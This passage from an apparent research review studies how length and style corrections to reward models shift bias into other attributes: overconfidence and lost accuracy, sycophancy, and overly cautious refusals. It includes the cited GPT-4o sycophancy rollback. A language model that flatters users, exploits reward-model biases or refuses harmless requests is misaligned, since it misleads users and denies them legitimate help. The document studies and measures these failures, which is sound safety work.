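The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs at each value. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The trained models then answered 1,000 free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that each answer was right. The separation score is the chance that a correct answer receives higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

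| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation score | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
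| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage at λ = 8. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization shifted from length to confidence, because penalizing tokens discourages hedging and reward models tend to score confident wording higher.

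That explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. Stated confidence rose by 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. About four fifths of the growing gap between them comes from the drop in accuracy, which a preference for confident wording does not obviously explain. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model scored the trained model's responses higher when they stated more confidence, or measure whether refusals became more common.

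The four runs at λ = 8 also seem to have differed a lot. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions gives a single run a margin of error of only about 3 points, so most of the interval's width must come from differences between runs. One or two bad runs could have lowered the average considerably.

The harm also depends on the size of the penalty. At λ = 4, the penalty roughly cancelled the growth in length caused by the reward model, leaving responses about as long as before training. Changes in confidence and accuracy were small and mostly within the margin of error. Clear damage appeared only at λ = 8, where responses became clearly shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as substitution rather than overcorrection because a second attribute changed. But the penalty also removed much more than the extra length,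 so a milder correction might have avoided most of the harm.

Counterfactual pairs could avoid one likely cause of this problem. A penalty on tokens treats "perhaps" like any other extra word, whereas a well-made pair that varies padding keeps the same hedges in both versions. A careless rewriting model may drop hedges when it shortens a response, and training on its rewrites could have an effect similar to the penalty's. Developers can check for this before training by counting hedging expressions in the long and short versions.

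Two other experiments with length corrections found changes in different attributes. Shinoda and colleagues saw more exclamation marks with one reward model, as described earlier. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied a similar length penalty to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. They showed this with examples but did not compare against a model trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

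The attribute that changes seems to depend on both the reward model and the language model. A developer who corrects for length should watch confidence first, but other attributes may change too.

### Length and sycophancy

The length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, measured as how often the language model abandoned a correct answer after an objection. The model did so in 58% of cases with no penalty, 65% with the moderate penalty and 60% with the strong one. The starting model's rate was already 65%, which Lamparth and colleagues suggest left little room for an increase.

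They also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 existing responses from eight language models. The models were responding to posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault. A language model labeled whether each response endorsed the poster's behavior.

Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average, or roughly 20 words, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). In this setting, criticism apparently takes more words than approval. By the earlier formula, this negative correlation means removing a reward for length could increase endorsement.

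The link depends on how sycophancy is measured. The researchers also had each model's one-word verdict on whether the poster was at fault. When the verdict cleared the poster, the model's response was only 15 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 characters shorter to 0.3 longer. The two measures agreed moderately, on 72.1% of responses, and the verdict came from a different query than the response whose length was measured.

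Other findings that Lamparth and colleagues collect differ on whether responses get longer or shorter as models become more sycophantic. In one study, fine-tuning on warmer conversations made language models more sycophantic and shortened their average responses from 877 characters to 734. In another, training a language model to exploit a reward model's bias toward either verbosity or sycophancy increased both. The change in length may depend on the kind of sycophancy, since adding flattery lengthens an answer and leaving out criticism shortens it.

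This is another reason to treat flattery and agreement as separate attributes. Before correcting length, a developer can have the language model answer a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong, and check whether the shorter answers agree with the user more often. If they do, the augmentation set should probably also include pairs for agreement, with the correct response preferred.

### What augmentation experiments have measured

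These experiments used penalties or existing responses, so they do not show whether counterfactual augmentation causes the same shifts. The large study of length by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because it also trained language models on the corrected scores, but it did not report whether the models' confidence or sycophancy changed.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting reward model bias. None of them named a set of left-out attributes and reported how those attributes changed in the trained language model. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed only on a fixed test set can rule out substitution.

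A higher win rate is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong. In the length-penalty experiment, MMLU accuracy stayed the same while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, so a developer who measured only MMLU would have missed the drop. Overconfidence could also go undetected when a language model judges the answers, especially if the judge also scores confident answers higher.

### Correcting without naming stylistic attributes

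If any list of stylistic attributes leaves some out, it may be better not to name any. Srivastava and colleagues do this in Crome, the method described earlier that combines quality rewrites with ties on unrelated questions. They assume that a response's true value depends only on the question and a few quality attributes, so teaching the reward model what should affect the score should be easier than listing everything that should not.

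A language model first lists the quality attributes that matter for the question, and each rewrite changes one of them. For a question about the causes of global warming, one rewrite made the rejected answer more accurate by explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat.

That explanation also makes the answer longer, and Crome's ties are meant to offset such side effects. One tie pairs a question about the difference between two standards for connecting computer equipment with two answers about themes in the seventeenth-century comedy *The Chances*.

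Srivastava and colleagues then keep only the added pairs that a reward model trained on the original data gets wrong or is unsure about. This concentrates training on pairs that can still change the model.

On RewardBench, Srivastava and colleagues report gains of up to 12.4% in safety and 7.1% in reasoning. Language models trained with Crome's preferences also did better. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 59.9%, versus 52.4% for the uncorrected reward model, and responses were slightly shorter. When Crome was instead used to pick the best of several responses, refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common at every number of candidates. This increase is small, but it is one of the few published measurements of a left-out attribute after optimization. All the results on trained or selected responses come from one language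 model, Gemma 2 9B.

The strategy has two weaknesses. A neural reward model could learn to give all irrelevant answers similar scores and still favor long ones among relevant answers, in which case the ties would have little effect on how it scores relevant answers. The list of quality attributes can also reintroduce style. One of the published rewrites improves "conciseness", which is partly a correction for length. If the language model that writes the list includes conciseness for most questions, Crome may penalize useful detail even though nobody decided that it should.

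The earlier *RRM* (Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler approach, building extra training pairs by matching existing responses with prompts they were not written for. For the question about exercise, the short answer about the heart and sleep might be paired with a long, neatly formatted answer about tax law. The exercise answer is preferred because it is the only relevant one. Over many such pairs, long and short responses are preferred about equally often, and the same is true of every other attribute that does not depend on the prompt.

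This approach should also limit how much the reward model shifts to relying on left-out attributes, because it weakens many stylistic cues at once. Lamparth and colleagues report that training a language model on the resulting scores raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened its responses. The reward model's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

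However, shuffling prompts works poorly for attributes that depend on the prompt, so these still need their own pairs. For example, whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said, and whether a refusal is right depends on the request.

### Named and unnamed attributes compared

BiasReducer's evaluation includes a rare comparison of the two strategies. Liu and colleagues edited five reward models and also fine-tuned the same models in two ways as baselines. One baseline adapted the *RRM* procedure, and the other used counterfactual pairs built around the same named attributes as BiasReducer. Both mixed the added pairs with ordinary preference data. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the *RRM*-based baseline and then for the named-attribute baseline.

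| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard part | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 5.3 / 1.5 | 7.3 / 3.6 | 3.4 / 2.1 |
| GRM (3B) | 3.6 / 1.1 | 4.1 / 2.7 | 6.3 / 2.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 4.4 / 7.1 | 7.2 / 15.0 | 0.3 / 5.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 2.6 / −0.8 | −1.8 / −2.5 | 4.5 / 4.1 |
| GRM (8B) | 5.1 / 1.2 | 7.1 / 2.2 | 8.3 / 3.7 |
| Average | 4.2 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 3.5 |

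The *RRM*-based baseline did better than the named attributes in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The three exceptions all involve RM-Mistral-7B, where the named attributes did better by 2.6 to 7.8 points. Without that model, the average gains on RM-Bench would be 4.2 for the baseline and 0.7 for the named attributes. The corresponding gains would be 4.2 and 1.5 on Arena-StyleConflict, and 5.6 and 3.0 on JudgeBiasBench.

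RM-Mistral-7B had the lowest starting accuracy on both RM-Bench and Arena-StyleConflict, at 44.6% and 20.3%. Perhaps named attributes help most when a reward model has strong biases that the list covers. One model is too little evidence to be sure, but this would support auditing a reward model before deciding what to vary.

The comparison shows that pairs built without a list can match or beat pairs built from one on benchmarks for stylistic bias, but it is weaker evidence about how a well-chosen augmentation set would perform. Liu and colleagues used one list for all five reward models and did not check it against a human baseline, so some pairs may have corrected for attributes that a model did not overvalue. They also adapted *RRM*, which normally trains a reward model from a base language model, to reward models that had already been trained. Neither baseline therefore shows how well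 its strategy can work.

There was no control trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. In *RewardExplainer*, ordinary data alone accounted for more than half of the gain on one benchmark. Part of the gain in both columns may therefore be unrelated to the added pairs, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either gain.

The benchmarks also limit what the comparison can show about left-out attributes. JudgeBiasBench tests seven biases, and some of them, such as appeals to authority and emotional tone, are not among the named attributes. An advantage on those would be direct evidence for the unnamed strategy, but the published results for the two baselines give only an average over all seven. On Arena-StyleConflict, as noted earlier, a model that had started to undervalue length would score well. Liu and colleagues did not train language models on either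 baseline's scores, so the comparison cannot show which strategy causes more bias substitution.

Developers can combine the strategies. They could use named pairs for the two or three attributes with the widest gaps in the audit, and for agreement and refusals, which shuffled prompts handle poorly. Pairs with unrelated questions could then reduce the effect of stylistic attributes that nobody has named. The BiasReducer experiments did not test this combination, and the extra ties could partly undo a penalty on an attribute that people dislike, such as jargon. A developer who tries the combination should therefore compare it with named pairs alone, using the same reward model and total number of added pairs.

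## Testing the choice after training

The easiest way to check an augmentation set is to repeat the audit on the fine-tuned reward model. Public benchmarks add prompts and attributes that the developer did not think of. The most informative test is to use the old and new reward models separately to select a language model's responses or train the language model, and then compare the resulting responses.

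### Repeating the audit with held-out attributes

Repeating the audit takes little work because the developer can reuse the human votes and only has to score the pairs again. The pairs should come from prompts that the developer did not use for training or for deciding when to stop training.

Double rewrites matter even more here than in the first audit. Only the rejected responses in the added training pairs are rewrites, so a reward model could lower its training loss by penalizing traces of GPT-4o's style instead of the attribute. This would look like success in an audit that compared originals with single rewrites. Using a different rewriting model for the audit also helps guard against this mistake.

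The audit should include attributes that the developer left out of training. A developer who trains on length, jargon and vagueness could hold out lists, hedging and flattery. At least one held-out attribute should be overvalued before training, to show whether the training generalizes, and at least one should already match the human baseline, as lists did, to show whether the training does harm.

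Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, used a similar design to test edits to the reward head, with no added training pairs. For each of eight reward models, they corrected three or four weak subcategories of a benchmark and also tested the others. Accuracy on the corrected subcategories rose by 15 to 36 points. The paper reports gains on the remaining subcategories for all eight models, but its results table shows small declines for three. For two of these, accuracy on polished but flawed answers fell by 4.7 points, or about nine of 193 pairs.

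A change in a held-out attribute is hard to interpret without a control trained on the same amount of ordinary data. In *RewardExplainer*, the Skywork model's accuracy on a sycophancy category fell from 79.5% to 77.1% after training on the targeted pairs. The control fell further, to 76.2%, so the decline may not be a side effect of those pairs. Ordinary data also lowered this accuracy for the other two reward models, by 2.4 and 5.2 points, whereas the targeted pairs raised it. The category has 210 test pairs, so the Skywork model's decline amounts to five pairs.

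The earlier margin-of-error formula for the gap between skew and human baseline also works for a change in skew. The share of changed verdicts replaces miscalibration, and the net change replaces the gap. If 10% of verdicts change on 200 pairs and the changes nearly cancel out, the margin is about 4.4 points. To rule out a side effect of 2 points, a developer would need almost 1,000 pairs.

### What three public benchmarks cover

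RM-Bench has about 1,330 prompts. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes each prompt as having three correct and three incorrect responses, with one of each in a concise style, a detailed plain style and a detailed markdown style. Comparing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, of which three belong to the hard part, three belong to the easy part and three have matching styles.

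This design can reveal overcorrection, because a reward model that penalizes elaborate answers will lose accuracy on the easy part. A developer can also split the hard part by stylistic attribute. Comparing a concise correct response with a detailed incorrect one in plain text mainly tests length and detail, while comparing plain text with markdown mainly tests markup.

In *RM-Bench* (2024), even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat random guessing when style favored the wrong answer. The eight models tested for *HARVE* scored between 44.4% and 69.4% on the hard part of the benchmark before any correction, but their scores varied widely by type of prompt. All eight scored at least 88% on prompts that call for a refusal, while seven scored below 33% on ordinary chat, so style usually outweighed correctness there. A developer of a chat product should therefore check the chat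 score separately.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. Nine apply to reward models that score one response at a time: length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone, concreteness, gender and race. For the first seven, a language model adds the attribute to the worse response in a human-labeled pair and weakens or removes it in the better one. For gender and race, the better response begins with a statement such as "I am a woman." A second language model checks that the better response is still better.

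The main measure is the share of correct judgments that become wrong after these changes. The table gives this share for four reward models with 8 billion parameters. The overall figure covers all nine biases.

| Reward model | Accuracy before changes | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Sycophancy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama) | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
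| Skywork-V2 (Qwen) | 80.3% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| GRM-Llama3 | 79.8% | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 16.6% | 23.0% |

Ordinary accuracy does not predict resistance to bias. The Skywork-V2 model built on Llama and the RB2 model are almost equally accurate on the original pairs, but the RB2 model changes a correct judgment to a wrong one twice as often.

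However, the measure counts changes in only one direction, and rewriting can also flip close judgments at random. For the Llama-based Skywork model, 288 correct judgments became wrong and 243 wrong ones became correct. Its accuracy therefore fell by only 1.5 points, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues found was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). A developer should report both counts.

RewardHackBench, introduced in *HARVE*, has 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories. About two thirds concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each, such as an invented court case, heavier legal jargon, a missing part of a legal test or reasoning slanted toward the user's side. The remaining 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and test off-topic answers and polished answers with errors.

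The eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. Two subcategories are especially useful for testing hedging because the bad answer hedges too little in one and too much in the other. The first removes appropriate caveats from a legal answer, and the second replaces the answer with disclaimers. GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, chose the good answer in only 21.4% of pairs in the first but 98.6% in the second. Penalizing all hedging would produce this pattern, although a model may also reject disclaimers simply because they don't answer the question.

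The table summarizes how the benchmarks cover the attributes discussed earlier.

| Attribute | RM-Bench | JudgeBiasBench | RewardHackBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Together with detail | Yes | No, legal pairs have matched lengths |
| Markdown structure | As a whole | As a whole | No |
| Jargon | No | Partly, under concreteness | Legal jargon |
| Vagueness | No | Only its opposite, concreteness | No |
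| Hedging and confidence | No | Assertive wording | Missing caveats, excess disclaimers |
| Flattery and agreement | No | Yes, combined | Agreement in legal reasoning |
| Warmth and emojis | No | Emotional tone | No |
| Refusal phrasing | Only whether to refuse | No | No |

None of them directly covers vagueness or the wording of refusals, so a developer who varies either of these needs custom pairs to test it. JudgeBiasBench also cannot detect overcorrection on its seven stylistic biases, because the attribute always appears in the worse response. A reward model that heavily penalized every attribute would score very well on those biases.

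### Why a fixed set of responses is not enough

Audits and reward model benchmarks measure scores on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. Developers ultimately care about the policy-induced distribution, the responses a language model produces after being trained or selected using the reward model's scores. The same correction can have different effects on different language models.

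Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the audit distribution can rule out substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, audit data and true quality for every response, but different starting language models. The correction leads to a different outcome in each case: success, contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. Any score on the audit data, even one that uses the true quality of each response, is identical in all four cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

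For example, suppose that a correction subtracts length from the reward, removing a weight of 1. Suppose also that quality, length and confidence are normally distributed with variance 1 in the starting model's responses, and that the coefficient β is 1. By the formula in the previous section, the correction then lowers the averages of quality and confidence, each by its correlation with length.

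| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The correlations in the table are in the starting model's own responses, so an audit of stored benchmark responses would miss them. Auditing responses from the language model that the developer plans to train is therefore an easy improvement. It still cannot show how training will change the responses, especially if the relationships are not linear.

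The theorem shows that a misleading audit is possible, not that it is common. But Lamparth and colleagues cite a real example of poor transfer. In a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model after reinforcement learning.

A companion theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring how true quality and every other spurious attribute change between a language model optimized with the original scores and one optimized with the corrected scores. If quality improves, the result is a success when the other attributes stay the same and a contaminated success when one of them changes. If quality falls, the result is overcorrection when the other attributes stay the same and substitution when one of them changes.

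This result is close to a restatement of the definitions, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same quantities. Its value is in specifying what a developer has to measure, and its assumptions are demanding:

- The developer has a list of attributes and knows which ones are spurious. No attribute on the list may be an exact combination of the others.
- The developer can measure true quality. In practice, correctness or careful human judgment has to stand in for it.
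- Both language models have reached the optimum of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A short training run only approximates this.
- Average changes are informative. If confidence rises on half the prompts and falls equally on the other half, the average will not change.

Real measurements are never exactly zero, so the developer also has to decide in advance how large a change counts.

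An incomplete list of attributes leads to a wrong diagnosis. If the developer in the example does not measure confidence, contaminated success looks like success, and substitution looks like overcorrection. The developer might then weaken the length correction when adding pairs for confidence would be better. The fall in quality would still be visible, because measuring quality does not depend on the list. Correctness is therefore the most important measurement for detecting harm from unlisted attributes. If quality does not fall, passing the test establishes only what Lamparth and colleagues call "no substitution within the measured panel."

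### A length calibration that passed its audit

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a length calibration published by Huang and colleagues (2025), which is similar to the one Shinoda and colleagues tested and adds no training pairs. On responses to AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037, almost eliminating length bias by this measure.

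That correlation pools the responses to all prompts, but a reward model selects among responses to the same prompt. Within AlpacaEval prompts, the four strongest reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this negative correlation with length was larger in magnitude than the original correlation. On the math problems in GSM8K, all five models favored longer responses after the correction, and the four strongest did so more than before.

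Four invented responses show how a pooled correlation can hide a bias.

| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name a capital city and describe it | 100 | 1.0 |
| Name a capital city and describe it | 200 | 0.0 |
| Explain the causes of a war | 300 | 1.5 |
| Explain the causes of a war | 400 | 0.5 |

The correlation between length and score across all four responses is zero, even though the shorter response to each prompt scores one point higher. An audit should therefore measure length bias within prompts, which comparing counterfactual pairs does automatically.

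When the corrected reward models picked the best of several responses, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its original level in two cases and improved in two others. In one case, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. The pooled correlation did not reveal these losses.

Few published corrections have faced such a test. Of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, five had at least one setting in which true quality fell, and for two of those the evidence comes from the new tests. Another 12 reported better results for trained or selected responses, and the remaining 13 did not measure how the quality of such responses changed. None tracked a stated list of left-out attributes, so none supplied the evidence needed to certify success. This does not mean that the corrections failed. The standard is new, so most of these works could not have been designed to meet it.

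### Comparing selected and trained responses

The simplest test on a language model's own responses is best-of-N selection. It requires no training and gives both reward models the same choices.

1. Choose at least two starting language models from different families, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. Collect prompts like those the product will receive, along with questions that have known answers.
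2. Have each language model write N responses to every prompt, for example 64.
3. Let the old and new reward models each pick their highest-scoring response from the same N.
4. Compare the two sets of picks on length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and on any other attribute from the audit.

The developer can test confidence by counting hedges and comparing stated probabilities with accuracy. Prompts that test sycophancy should again include both correct and incorrect user guesses. Tests of correctness need free-form questions as well as multiple-choice ones, because only free-form accuracy fell in the length-penalty experiment.

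Best-of-N selection can only find responses that the starting model already writes, but reinforcement learning can make rare behaviors common. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore also do several short training runs with each reward model, since individual runs can differ widely.

The spread of the scores also matters in training. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. If a correction shrinks the scores, the language model will change less, and that alone may make it less verbose or sycophantic than under the old scores. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after correction. A developer can also rescale the new scores to match the old spread before training. Best-of-N selection does not have this problem because it depends only on which response scores highest.

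The BiasReducer experiments are fairly close to this test, although they again concern edits to the reward head. Liu and colleagues trained two language models with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10, and also rated their unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, where lower is better.

| Language model | Reward model used | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
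| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward model made both language models wordier and more sycophantic. The edited one avoided most or all of both increases, with rated quality higher for Qwen and the same for Llama. Liu and colleagues also found less verbosity and sycophancy when they used the edited reward model for best-of-N selection, with up to 256 responses per prompt.

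These results are encouraging, but they do not rule out substitution. The comparison did not measure confidence or correctness, and a judge may give confident mistakes high marks for quality. Llama's responses also became slightly shorter than before training, and in the length-penalty experiment, accuracy fell sharply when that happened. A few hundred factual questions would have shown whether accuracy fell here too. The reward model was also a favorable choice, because its accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict had improved the most of any model in the study.

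### When nobody measures the attribute

Tests on a trained language model can miss an attribute not on the list. OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

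OpenAI had evaluated the trained model itself, not just a reward model on a fixed benchmark. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to decide on the release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

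The testers noticed something that the measurements did not detect, which is a good reason to read responses without a checklist. A developer can show people or a language model pairs of responses, one from a model trained with the old reward model and one from a model trained with the new one, and ask how they differ without revealing which is which. If the same difference comes up repeatedly, the developer can measure it on more prompts and use rewrites to test whether the reward model favors it. The next audit should include any attribute that passes both checks.
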